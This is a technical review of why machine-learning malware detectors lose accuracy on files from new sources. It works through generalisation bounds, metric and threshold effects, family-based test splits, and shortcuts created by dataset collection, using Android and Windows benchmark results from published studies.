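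To prove the bound, let h* be the detector that achieves λ. On the shifted files, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on the source files, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound. Swapping the source and shifted files in the proof gives the same bound in the other direction, so h's error rates on the two sets of files differ by at most ½ d(S, T) + λ.

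For malware, ε_S is the error on the source test set, which researchers routinely measure. The divergence is large when the collections contain different programs, compilers or packers that the detectors can distinguish. The joint error λ is large when the same features are associated with different labels in the two collections. For example, if a packer is common only in malware in one collection and only in goodware in the other, a detector that relies on it must misclassify files in at least one of them.

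Measuring λ requires labels from the shifted distribution. With the classes weighted equally, the Elastic-Net model trained on Group B misclassifies 7.5% of Group B and 13% of Group A, so λ for that type of model is at most about 20.5%. But anyone with the labels needed for this calculation can measure the 13% error directly and doesn't need a bound.

Estimating the divergence requires no malware labels. Ben-David and colleagues suggest labelling every source file 0 and every shifted file 1 and training a classifier to tell them apart. If its error rates on the two kinds of file are e₀ and e₁, the estimate is 2(1 − e₀ − e₁). If the classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong, the estimate is 1.8, and half of that is 0.9. With a source error of 7.5%, the bound on the shifted error is then 97.5% before adding λ, although random guessing would be wrong only 50% of the time. Strictly, the bound uses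 classifiers that predict where two detectors disagree, and these normally give a divergence at least as large.

A finite sample adds another term, 4√((2v ln 2m + ln(2/δ))/m). Here m is the number of unlabelled files from each source, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of files that detectors in H can label in every possible way. For a linear model with 200,000 weights, it is 200,000. With 400,000 files from each source, the extra term is about 14.7, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

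Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had computed the full value. They then calculated four bounds for networks that classify digits and chest X-rays. They made two favourable assumptions, that labels mean the same in the source and shifted data and that every kind of shifted image can also occur in the source. All four bounds still exceeded 1, which made them uninformative. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. The second assumption often fails in malware detection, because a new family may resemble nothing in the training data.

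Another reason the bound can't show whether a particular detector has overfitted is that the divergence and λ depend only on H and the two populations. Every detector in H with the same source error therefore gets the same bound, whether or not it relies on a shortcut.

### Gaps that say little about the detector

A poor detector can have a small gap. One that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 50% on any test set, so its gap is zero. The 4-gram models show a milder version of this. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the two scores it is calculated from.

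The threshold can also produce a gap. Suppose every score falls by the same amount on the shifted files, so that the detector catches 60% of malware instead of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of goodware instead of 5%. Balanced accuracy then drops from 92.5% to 79.5%, a gap of 13 points, but AUC stays the same.

F1 depends on the share of malware in the test set as well. If π is that share, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

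F1 = 2πT / (πT + π + (1 − π)F)

Consider a detector that always catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of goodware.

| Share of malware | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The detector's F1 falls by 0.32 when the source test set changes from balanced to 1% malware, even though its error rate on each class stays the same. The second set has more goodware for each malicious file, so the detector raises more false alarms for each one it catches.

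A change in the share of malware can also hide a real loss in performance. If the share rises from 10% to 50% while the detector's true positive rate falls from 90% to 83%, F1 stays at 0.90. Researchers can avoid both problems by reweighting the test sets to have the same share of malware, or by reporting the true and false positive rates separately.

### Chance and repeated testing

Some of any gap is luck in the choice of test files. For balanced accuracy, the standard error on one test set is

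½ √( T(1 − T)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀ )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of malicious and benign files. The variances of the two test sets add up, so the gap is less certain than either score. With test sets as large as Groups A and B, a 95% confidence interval for the 5.5-point gap is roughly ±0.3 points, assuming similar error rates in both classes. With 500 files per class in each set, it would be about ±2.6.

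These figures are calculated as if files were independent, but members of a malware family are often near-copies. Suppose a test set has 40,000 malicious files in 400 equal families, and a detector catches or misses each family as a whole. The standard error of a 90% recall is then 1.5 points, ten times what it would be for independent files, because there are only 400 independent cases. Resampling whole families instead of single files gives a more accurate interval.

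If researchers try many designs and keep the one that scores best on the shifted test set, that score is partly luck. Suppose 20 designs are equally good but their measured scores differ by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best will look about 1.9 points better than average. Its gap will look smaller too, even though it generalises no better than the others.

This may have affected MalConv. Raff and colleagues tried many other networks and report test results for several of those they rejected. They also mention difficulty in generalising to both the Group A and Group B test files during development. They do not explain how they used the test scores to choose the final design, so the size of any bias is unknown. Testing the final design on a third collection, unused until then, would have avoided this possible bias.

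### Comparing a model with the trend

Another approach is to ask whether a model does better or worse on the shifted files than its source score would predict. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on images in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models in all, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to deep networks. They trained each model on one dataset, tested it on images from the same source and from a shifted one, and plotted its source accuracy against its shifted accuracy.

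In most of the comparisons, the points lay close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a later reconstruction of that set, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, training time or number of training images moved its point along the line but not away from it.

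The line appears after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area below it. The fitted relation is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, whatever its gap.

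For example, with b = 1 and a = −0.44, models on the line have these accuracies:

| Source accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shift gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 53.4% | 16.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 88.6% | 6.4 | 0 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 2.0 | 0 |

The gaps range from 2 to 16.6 points, but none of these models does unusually well or badly on the shifted set for its source accuracy. A model that scored 90% on the source and 84% on the shifted set would have an effective robustness of +4 points. Positive effective robustness is better evidence than a small gap that a model's features carry over, because it accounts for the model's source accuracy.

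The method only works if accuracy on the new data follows a line when plotted against accuracy on the original data. Miller and colleagues found no tight relation between the two for tumour detection in tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one, and averaging each design over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Most of the shift came from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. Tumour detection resembles malware detection more than the photograph tasks do, since both have two classes and data that carry traces of their source.

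Models with better source accuracy can even do worse after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can cause this reversal. Shortcuts can have the same effect. For linear classifiers, the paper also gives conditions under which the error after a shift is provably large. Malware collections have labels from antivirus products that disagree and often hundreds of thousands of features, so a reversal is a real possibility.

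Nobody appears to have published such a test for malware detectors, and none of Miller and colleagues' datasets contains malware. The few scores available aren't encouraging, since the three *EXE-Bench* detectors compared earlier have source F1 scores within 0.01 of each other but range from 0.52 to 0.78 on the later collection. Three detectors are too few to establish or rule out a trend, though the benchmark's full set of 30 might be enough for a first attempt.

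### Harder tests from whole families

Researchers can also create a shift on purpose. *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed splits in which no malware family appears in both training and test files, to make improvements easier to measure. Security companies care about changes as small as 0.1%, but public datasets are usually too small to detect them when every model already scores above 90%.

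They took benign files from EMBER and 10,000 malware files from each of 184 families in VirusShare. They trained a separate MalConv on each family, using 8,000 malicious and 8,000 benign files, and measured how much of every other family it caught. This gave a 184-by-184 table of recall rates. They then used a random search to look for ten training families and ten test families where the recall for every pair was close to a target: 90% for an easy split, 50% for a medium one and 25% for a hard one. They started with a tolerance of five points and widened it if the search got stuck. They made ten splits at each level, each with 160,000 training files and 40,000 test files.

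The table gives the published scores in percent. MalConvGCT is a later version of MalConv, and XGBoost refers to boosted decision trees that use EMBER's features.

| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard | Ordinary minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte 6-grams | 94.87 | 79.48 | 66.06 | 58.52 | 36.35 |
| MalConv | 91.14 | 85.88 | 63.81 | 44.73 | 46.41 |
| MalConvGCT | 93.29 | 83.43 | 61.51 | 33.49 | 59.80 |
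| XGBoost | 99.64 | 99.08 | 90.80 | 72.80 | 26.84 |

The figures that Patel and colleagues call accuracy may be recall, which they plot elsewhere for the same splits. The test sets appear to be balanced, so accuracy this low would mean that two detectors did much worse than guessing, which would be odd. If the figures are recall, the table does not include false alarms.

XGBoost falls by almost 27 points on the hard splits, even though MalConv's failures determined which families went into them. Some families are evidently hard to recognise after training on others, with either kind of feature. The search picked combinations of families that MalConv in particular classified poorly, so the n-grams' better results on the hard splits are weak evidence that they generalise better.

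Simpler ways of choosing families worked badly. Training on the five families that generalised best gave an average recall of about 70%, but recall varied hugely between test families. A detector trained on the ten that generalised worst caught nearly all the malware from those ten families and almost none from any others.

These splits give researchers a repeatable test on unfamiliar malware. But the size of the gap depends largely on the target recall they choose, and the same detector can lose 5 points or 46. The goodware comes from the same dataset in training and testing, so the test would miss a detector's reliance on a shortcut like Microsoft's name. The gap therefore shows how much a detector depends on having seen related malware, which is a narrower question than whether it has overfitted to its source.

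### How recent papers read the gap

Tran and colleagues use gaps to compare four networks that classify Android apps from their function call graphs, in which each node is a function and each link a call. The task has five classes, four of malware and one of goodware, and the shifted set replaces each strain of malware with another from the same broad family. GCN and GIN pass information between functions that call each other, while GPS and Exphormer are transformers, which can also relate distant functions. They report that the transformers do better on the source data but worse after the shift, and attribute this to a closer fit to the training distribution.

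The group also fine-tuned each network on labelled files from the shifted distribution. Taking the fine-tuned network as the reference gives a rough decomposition for the versions that use only the shape of the graph, in percent accuracy:

| Network | Source | Shifted | Shift gap | After fine-tuning | Transfer loss | Difficulty difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.7 | 48.1 | 37.6 | 81.4 | 33.3 | 4.3 |
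| GIN | 90.4 | 47.4 | 43.0 | 86.4 | 39.0 | 4.0 |
| GPS | 93.5 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 92.7 | 44.5 | 0.8 |
| Exphormer | 93.3 | 48.4 | 44.9 | 93.3 | 44.9 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of each gap is transfer loss, so the shifted set is not much harder for a network trained on it. However, the fine-tuned accuracies are measured on the full dataset, which may include files used for fine-tuning. This overlap would exaggerate the transfer loss.

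The transformers have the widest gaps, but all four networks score between 47.4% and 48.4% on the shifted set. GPS has a wider gap than GCN only because it does better on the source files. Its transfer loss is also larger, because it learns more from the shifted files once it has their labels. These results are therefore no reason to prefer GCN for unfamiliar malware.

A better comparison comes from networks that also receive facts about each function and a language model's numerical summary of its code. In one version, which removes functions with missing information, all four networks score between 94.2% and 95.2% on the source. On the shifted set, GIN scores 61.6%, GCN 59.7%, GPS 55.6% and Exphormer 52.4%. Because the source scores are so close, the lower shifted scores of GPS and Exphormer support the claim about transformers. The pattern is weaker when the missing values are filled with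 zeros instead, with GCN scoring 58.9%, GIN 56.3%, Exphormer 55.9% and GPS 55.0%. Each figure averages only three training runs, and for some networks the runs differ by a point or two.

Gaps can also mislead when a paper reports only its best scores. The main results table in the paper lists the best result on each dataset separately, so GCN's 95.2% on the source dataset and 60.3% on the shifted one come from networks with different features. The 34.9-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much either network's score fell.

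The size of a gap also depends on the benchmark. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) followed Android detectors that receive a limited number of new labels every month. On the Hypercube dataset, every method's monthly F1 tended to fall. The group also ran several of these methods on three other datasets, with settings adapted to each, and found a mild decline on one and none on the other two. Someone who saw only those two could have concluded that the detectors had no problem with new files. Herzog and colleagues also test whether a detector is less confident when it is wrong, since they do not consider the decline enough to judge it by.

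### When a gap supports a charge of overfitting

A wide gap is good evidence that a detector has overfitted to its source if the following conditions hold:

- The two test sets use the same labelling rule, and the score does not depend on the share of malware.
- The gap also appears in AUC, or most of it remains after refitting the threshold on a few labelled files from the new source.
- The gap is clearly larger than the variation between training runs and between malware families, and nobody used the shifted files to choose the model.
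- The transfer loss is large when measured against a reference model that has no known shortcut of its own.
- Either inspection finds that the detector relies on a feature peculiar to its source, or another model trained on the same files, with a similar source score, does much better on the same shifted files.

The last condition distinguishes overfitting from a lack of information. If every model trained on a collection misses the same new malware and inspection finds no shortcut, the collection may contain nothing that would help a model recognise that malware.

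The models trained on Group A come close to meeting all of these conditions. They use the Microsoft shortcut, the header models among them also lose AUC, and the transfer loss is large. The Elastic-Net model trained on 400,000 files from Group B does not meet them, because its gap disappears when measured in AUC and its reference model uses the Microsoft shortcut. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues' case against MalConv meets the last condition because they compare it with decision trees, but they report the gap in F1 at a fixed threshold, so part of it may come from the threshold or the share of malware.

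## Detectors tested on files collected elsewhere

When the malware and goodware in a training set come from different sources, a file's source predicts its label. The Microsoft files in Group A are one example. Researchers have since reproduced the problem in controlled experiments by varying which app stores they drew each class of Android app from, and have tested Windows detectors on public collections that other groups assembled.

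### How a collection method becomes a shortcut

Much recent Android research draws on AndroZoo, an archive that gathers apps from Google Play, several Chinese markets and other sources, and records how many antivirus products flag each one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 80% of apps drawn at random from the archive come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese markets. Someone who samples at random and labels apps by antivirus detections will therefore unintentionally get most of the goodware from one store and most of the malware from others.

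Apps contain traces of the store they come from. An app written for Google Play may link to its own page there, and apps for different regions probably use different advertising and payment services. Feature extractors pick up these traces; DREBIN, for example, turns every network address in the code into a feature.

The model learns to rely on traces of a file's origin because they reduce the training loss. Like the Microsoft text in Group A, these traces also work on held-out files from the same collection, and they fail only on files whose origin no longer predicts their label.

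*Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of the malware in APIGraph, a popular Android dataset, appears in the VirusShare archive, but only 0.07% of the goodware does. By these figures, if malware makes up 10% of the test files, a rule that flags every VirusShare app and nothing else has an F1 of about 0.90 without examining any app's contents. A detector can't see which archive an app came from, but it can gain part of that score from any trace that correlates with the archive. All five detectors tested in the paper did better on APIGraph than on Transcendent, a dataset from the same years in which about half of the malware appears on Google Play. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including how they date apps, so markets may explain only part of the difference.

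The labelling rule also helps decide which files enter the collection. A threshold of 4 detections keeps 44% of the flagged apps in AndroZoo, while a threshold of 15 keeps 14%. The stricter rule also favours certain sources, such as VirusShare. Raising the threshold to get cleaner labels may therefore strengthen the link between a file's label and its source.

### An early warning from Android

Arp and colleagues distinguish sampling bias, where the collected data do not represent the files a detector will be used on, from spurious correlations, which a detector can use as shortcuts. Sampling bias often creates these shortcuts, but a collection can be unrepresentative without containing any, for instance if it has too few worms.

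"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, with two reviewers for each paper, and found sampling bias at least partly present in 90%. The reviewers marked shortcuts as present in only 20%. That is probably an undercount, since they often couldn't tell whether a model relied on shortcuts when the paper didn't try to explain the model's decisions.

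They also ran a small experiment with two datasets that shared the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The first added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina, and the second added 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. A linear model with DREBIN's features had a recall of 96.4% on the first dataset and 84.6% on the second. With features based on sequences of instructions, recall was 88.3% on the first and 73.4% on the second. The DREBIN model's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points because ten in every eleven apps were benign.

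Each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, so these drops are not shift gaps. Malware on Google Play could just be harder to recognise, perhaps because it has already passed Google's own checks. Better evidence for a shortcut comes from the DREBIN model, in which the address play.google.com was among the five features that pointed most strongly to goodware.

Whether a detector should rely on signs of a file's origin also depends on where it will be used. A scanner for phones that install apps from many markets could reasonably treat the market as weak evidence of whether an app is malicious, but a scanner for Google Play can't, because all the apps it checks come from there. Arp and colleagues recommend stating the detector's purpose in advance and checking whether the features it relies on fit that purpose.

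### Moving detectors between app markets

Chow and colleagues cross-tested detectors between Google Play and a group of third-party markets. They took 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from each source through AndroZoo. Each training set had 20,000 apps, half of them malicious, and each test set had 5,000, of which 10% were malicious. They averaged the results over five runs.

The five detectors cover a range of designs:

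- DREBIN is the linear model described earlier.
- DeepDREBIN gives DREBIN's features to a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units.
- MalScan uses a random forest on measures of how central each sensitive function is in the app's call graph.
- RAMDA is a deep network that takes permissions, intents and sensitive API calls.
- HCC is a deep network that also learns from malware family labels, so that related malware ends up close together in its internal representation.

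In the table, G stands for Google Play and T for the third-party markets. G→T means a detector trained on Google Play apps and tested on third-party apps. The scores are F1. The last three columns split the drop from G→G to G→T into transfer loss and difficulty difference.

| Detector | G→G | G→T | T→T | T→G | Shift gap | Transfer loss | Difficulty difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.776 | 0.265 | 0.658 | 0.415 | 0.511 | 0.393 | 0.118 |
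| DeepDREBIN | 0.788 | 0.247 | 0.699 | 0.290 | 0.541 | 0.452 | 0.089 |
| MalScan | 0.841 | 0.298 | 0.614 | 0.416 | 0.543 | 0.316 | 0.227 |
| RAMDA | 0.524 | 0.227 | 0.514 | 0.262 | 0.297 | 0.287 | 0.010 |
| HCC | 0.813 | 0.261 | 0.782 | 0.348 | 0.552 | 0.521 | 0.031 |

When 10% of apps are malware, a detector that calls every app malicious has an F1 of 0.18. All five detectors trained on Google Play apps score only slightly higher than that on third-party apps.

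Most of DREBIN's drop is transfer loss, with 0.393 of the gap coming from training on a different market from the one tested. The other 0.118 remains even after training on third-party apps, which are somewhat harder for DREBIN to classify. MalScan and HCC have almost the same gap, but the two components are split very differently. MalScan performs much worse on third-party apps whatever it is trained on, while HCC classifies them nearly as well as Google Play apps once its training data includes some.

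The paper's text gives DREBIN's drop as 0.551, but the scores in its table differ by 0.511. The text also presents a difference of 0.361 as the same measure in the other direction. That figure is a transfer loss, because it compares two models on the same Google Play test set (0.776 and 0.415). The shift gap for the model trained on third-party apps is only 0.243, because Google Play is an easier test set.

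DREBIN and DeepDREBIN use the same features and training files, so they can be compared directly. Whichever market the training apps come from, DeepDREBIN, a neural network, does slightly better than the linear DREBIN on that market and worse on the other. The difference is large when they are trained on third-party apps and tested on Google Play, where DeepDREBIN scores 0.290 and DREBIN 0.415. This is consistent with a more flexible model fitting its source more closely. But Chow and colleagues say only that the variance between runs is below 0.03, and a variance of 0.03 would mean a standard deviation of 0.17, which is larger than the difference between the two scores. If they meant that the standard deviation is below 0.03, the difference is much larger than the variation between runs.

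F1 also doesn't show how the detectors fail. A score of 0.265 could mean catching 15% of the malware with no false alarms, or catching 60% while flagging a third of the goodware. The paper doesn't give AUC for this experiment, so some of the loss may come from a badly placed threshold. It also doesn't describe matching the two groups of apps by date or malware family, and either could differ between markets. The experiment shows that detectors trained on one market perform badly on others, but not how much of the loss comes from shortcuts and how much from different kinds of malware.

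### When each class comes from a different market

In another part of the experiment, Chow and colleagues isolated the shortcut by training each detector on goodware from only one group of markets and malware from only the other. They then tested it on apps with the same arrangement and on apps with the markets swapped.

| Detector | Trained with goodware from G, malware from T: same arrangement | Markets swapped | Trained with goodware from T, malware from G: same arrangement | Markets swapped |
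|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.899 | 0.082 | 0.829 | 0.142 |
| DeepDREBIN | 0.904 | 0.067 | 0.856 | 0.116 |
| MalScan | 0.814 | 0.080 | 0.851 | 0.140 |
| RAMDA | 0.844 | 0.061 | 0.626 | 0.074 |
| HCC | 0.936 | 0.076 | 0.910 | 0.107 |

DeepDREBIN scores 0.904 when origin and label agree and 0.067 when they are reversed. An ordinary test would have produced only the first score, which is higher than any the network achieved within a single market. RAMDA gains most from using origin as a shortcut to the label. Its F1 is about 0.52 on either market alone, but 0.844 when the malware comes from third-party markets and the goodware from Google Play.

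MalScan shows that checking only suspiciously high scores can miss shortcuts. It scored 0.814 on the source test, slightly below the 0.841 it reached within Google Play, so the result does not look suspicious. But its score collapses like the others when the markets are swapped.

All the swapped F1 scores are below 0.18, the score from flagging every file, probably because the detectors now mistake third-party goodware for malware and Google Play malware for goodware. DeepDREBIN would score 0.067, for example, if it caught 20% of the malware and flagged 53% of the goodware. However, F1 also approaches zero when a detector flags almost nothing, and DeepDREBIN would get the same score if it caught 3.5% of the malware with no false alarms. True and false positive rates would distinguish these cases.

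### Training on several markets

The problem is fairly easy to fix when labelled apps from the other market are available. Chow and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 apps and varied the share that came from third-party markets, with both classes in the same proportion. The table gives F1 on third-party apps.

| Detector | No third-party apps in training | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
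| DREBIN | 0.265 | 0.573 | 0.659 | 0.658 |
| DeepDREBIN | 0.247 | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.699 |
| MalScan | 0.298 | 0.625 | 0.666 | 0.614 |
| RAMDA | 0.227 | 0.373 | 0.467 | 0.514 |
| HCC | 0.261 | 0.706 | 0.781 | 0.782 |

Replacing a fifth of the training apps with third-party apps recovers about 78% of DREBIN's transfer loss and 85% of HCC's. On Google Play, no detector loses more than 0.005, and some improve. For DREBIN and HCC, an even mix works as well on third-party apps as training on those apps alone, but it lowers their Google Play scores by 0.036 and 0.014. DeepDREBIN benefits less, and its score dips between 20% and 50% third-party apps, which may be chance.

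A mixed test set is less helpful than a mixed training set. When a fifth of the apps in both training and testing come from third-party markets, DREBIN scores 0.712 overall, with 0.774 on Google Play and 0.573 elsewhere. The overall score therefore mostly reflects the larger market. Chow and colleagues advise taking goodware and malware from the same market and reporting a separate score for each market. They followed the first recommendation in a new dataset of 159,839 apps, all from Google Play. This prevents a detector from using the market as a shortcut, but a score on the dataset gives little idea of how the detector would do on other stores.

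Labels from the new collection seem to matter more than the files themselves. Tran and colleagues tried three methods that adjust a trained network using only unlabelled files from the shifted set. With graph shape as the only input, none changed their GPS network's accuracy by more than 0.3 points, whereas fine-tuning on labelled files had raised it greatly.

### Windows collections with a common feature format

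Several public Windows datasets provide the 2,381 numbers of EMBER's second feature format, so a model trained on one can be run on the others without the original programs. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, used six of them:

- EMBER's 2018 edition has 800,000 labelled files from 2018 or earlier.
- BODMAS has about 134,000 files from August 2019 to September 2020.
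- ERMDS has about 107,000 files from 2022, built to test detectors against obfuscation of the source code, the finished program or its packing.
- SOREL-20M has nearly 20 million files from two security companies, Sophos and ReversingLabs.
- TRITIUM has about 37,000 files, with malware found in ordinary use in 2022.
- INFERNO has 1,432 malicious files made with the tools of red teams (security testers who imitate attackers), and as many benign ones.

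Vieira and colleagues trained four kinds of tree model on EMBER and BODMAS together, and again with ERMDS added. They reduced the features to 128, 256 or 384 numbers in two ways, which gave 24 combinations for each training set. The table shows results for LightGBM, a form of boosted decision trees, with 384 selected features. This combination did best on the source tests, so choosing it does not inflate the results on the other collections. All figures are percentages.

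| Test files | ERMDS in training | F1 | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source test set | no | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 91.3 |
| Source test set | yes | 98.1 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| TRITIUM | no | 98.2 | 99.8 | 96.3 | 81.1 |
| TRITIUM | yes | 98.1 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 77.5 |
| INFERNO | no | 92.3 | 97.7 | 86.5 | 81.9 |
| INFERNO | yes | 93.0 | 98.4 | 86.2 | 45.2 |
| SOREL-20M | no | 83.5 | 94.9 | 35.5 | 14.8 |
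| SOREL-20M | yes | 56.7 | 65.4 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| ERMDS | no | 83.7 | 55.0 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

The result for SOREL-20M depends heavily on the measure. The detector's AUC is 94.9%, but at a 0.1% false positive rate it catches 15% of the malware, compared with 91% on its source test set.

The age of the files is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Harang and Rudd (2020), who introduced SOREL-20M, recommend a test set of files first seen between January and April 2019, between the dates of EMBER and BODMAS. The same model ranks the files in TRITIUM almost perfectly, although that dataset is from 2022. How the files were gathered and labelled seems to matter more here than their age. For instance, SOREL-20M's labels come from the companies' own systems instead of a simple count of antivirus votes.

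SOREL-20M isn't unusually hard for models trained on it. Vieira and colleagues cite results for such models of about 99.8% AUC and more than 90% TPR at 0.1% FPR. Models trained on EMBER and BODMAS score about 5 points lower in AUC on SOREL-20M and at least 75 points lower in TPR at the same FPR, and the dataset's difficulty explains little of that gap. Some of it may come from having less training data, since the SOREL-20M models had 12.7 million training files, while EMBER and BODMAS together have fewer than a million labelled files.

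The high scores on TRITIUM and INFERNO are harder to interpret because Vieira and colleagues don't say where the benign files came from. If they resemble the goodware in EMBER, the tests mainly measure how well the detector identifies new malware. INFERNO is also too small to give a reliable result at the strictest false positive rate, 0.1%. That rate allows more than 2,800 false alarms on SOREL-20M but only about one among INFERNO's 1,432 benign files, so one or two benign programs that resemble malware could account for the fall from 81.9% to 45.2%.

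### What the obfuscated files did

When trained without ERMDS, LightGBM barely separates malicious from benign obfuscated files. Its AUC is 55%, close to guessing, although its F1 is 83.7%. Vieira and colleagues appear to list ERMDS as 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files, but the scores make sense only if these counts are swapped. Flagging every file as malicious would then give an F1 of 83.5%, almost the same as LightGBM's.

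Adding ERMDS to the training set hardly changes AUC on the source test and slightly improves it on INFERNO. The source test now includes ERMDS files, so its 99.8% AUC suggests that the detector can classify most of them after training on similar ones. The detector might still be relying on traces of how the dataset's makers produced the files, which would not help it detect other obfuscated malware.

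On SOREL-20M, adding ERMDS to the training data lowers AUC from 94.9% to 65.4%. F1 drops to 56.7%, compared with about 49% for flagging every file as malware. The choice of model explains some of the loss in AUC, because the best of the 24 combinations trained with ERMDS reaches 84.8%, but that is still more than ten points below the best one trained without it (95.4%).

Vieira and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between ERMDS and the other collections. A new shortcut may be responsible. If obfuscation is much more common in the malicious part of ERMDS, the model may learn to treat any sign of it as malicious, and SOREL-20M has millions of benign programs that could carry such signs. Nobody has inspected the trained models to check. By contrast, Chow and colleagues added equal numbers of malicious and benign apps from each market and saw no such effect. More varied training data can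 hurt if the new files introduce a new correlation between a file's origin and its label.

### Deep networks on other collections

The Windows results above are for tree-based models, and Vieira and colleagues leave deep models to future work. Such a test could use the feed-forward network that Harang and Rudd released, which takes the same features as input and was trained on SOREL-20M from five different random starts. Their paper tests it only on later files from SOREL-20M. The closest result for a deep detector on Windows is MalConv's drop in performance in *EXE-Bench*, where the test files differed from the training files in both source and date.

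Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, found much less loss on the related task of naming a file's family. They convert each file to a greyscale image, one pixel per byte, and train a network to place images from the same family close together. They identify a new file by finding its nearest neighbour in a gallery of labelled images. The method was right on 94% of files when trained and tested on the MalImg collection, and on 88.5% of MalImg files when trained on another collection, MalNet-Images-Tiny, a loss of about 5.5 points.

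This is an easier form of transfer than the others. The network's weights stay fixed, but the gallery contains labelled examples of the families it has to name. These help much as a few labelled files can help correct a threshold. The test also includes no goodware, so it can't show whether the network uses a shortcut to tell goodware from malware. A version trained on both collections named the correct family 73.1% of the time on 17 families absent from its training data.

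### New families and the make-up of the training set

The malware families in a collection can also make it misleading. For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) gathered 67,000 malicious Windows programs, 100 from each of 670 families. They took these from VirusTotal's live feed between August 2021 and March 2022. They obtained their 16,611 benign files by installing every package in Chocolatey, a software catalogue for Windows, on one clean machine.

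The paper keeps two other sets for testing. One has 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 families that do not appear in training. The other has 16,500 "singletons", malicious files that antivirus products had given only generic names. At least 20 products detect every file in both sets, so the files are clearly malicious.

The detectors are random forests, which average many decision trees. Dambra and colleagues considered neural networks but judged that they would need more training data than a balanced set of families could provide. They trained two versions of each forest, one on balanced data and one on unbalanced data. The balanced data had as much malware as goodware, with 24 or 25 files from every malware family. The unbalanced data had the same goodware but only 4,821 malicious files, and its family sizes followed those in MOTIF, an existing dataset in which 29% of families have a single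 file and another 41% have two to five.

| Features | Training families | Accuracy, source test | Singletons detected | New families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | balanced | 95.7% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Static | unbalanced | 96.0% | 81.0% | 65.3% |
| Dynamic | balanced | 92.9% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Dynamic | unbalanced | 92.4% | 32.8% | 85.5% |
| Both | balanced | 94.8% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
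| Both | unbalanced | 92.7% | 75.8% | 63.7% |

With static features, the two kinds of training differ by 0.3 points on the source test and by 13 to 16 points on the new files. The source test barely shows the difference because its family sizes are as uneven as those in the training data. About 70% of the families have five files or fewer, but they contain at most a third of the malware. The score therefore depends mostly on the large families, which have many examples in the training data. The set of new families has no such familiar groups, so a detector that learned little from the small families has less useful knowledge to apply.

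Dambra and colleagues prefer this explanation, and it is plausible, but the unbalanced set also has less than a third as much malware as the balanced set, and more than three benign files for each malicious one. Both differences could make a detector less likely to call a file malicious, which would lower its score on the new test sets because they contain only malware. A balanced set of 4,821 malicious files, about seven from each family, would separate the effect of uneven families from that of fewer examples.

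The detector with both kinds of features did slightly worse on singletons, where it scored 98.5%, than on malware in the source test, where its average recall was 99.1%. The missing goodware makes this look like an improvement, because the detector's overall figure in the source test, 94.8%, includes mistakes on goodware.

Changing the number of training families gives further evidence that coverage matters. Using static features, the detector caught 55.6% of malware from new families when trained on 70 families, 73.5% when trained on 370, and 81.5% when trained on all 670. On source tests, the same increase lowered F1 slightly, from about 0.96 to just below that, because a wider range of malware is harder to separate from goodware. A researcher who looked only at the source test would conclude that the extra families weren't worth collecting. The number of malicious training files may have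 grown with the number of families, so this experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of variety either.

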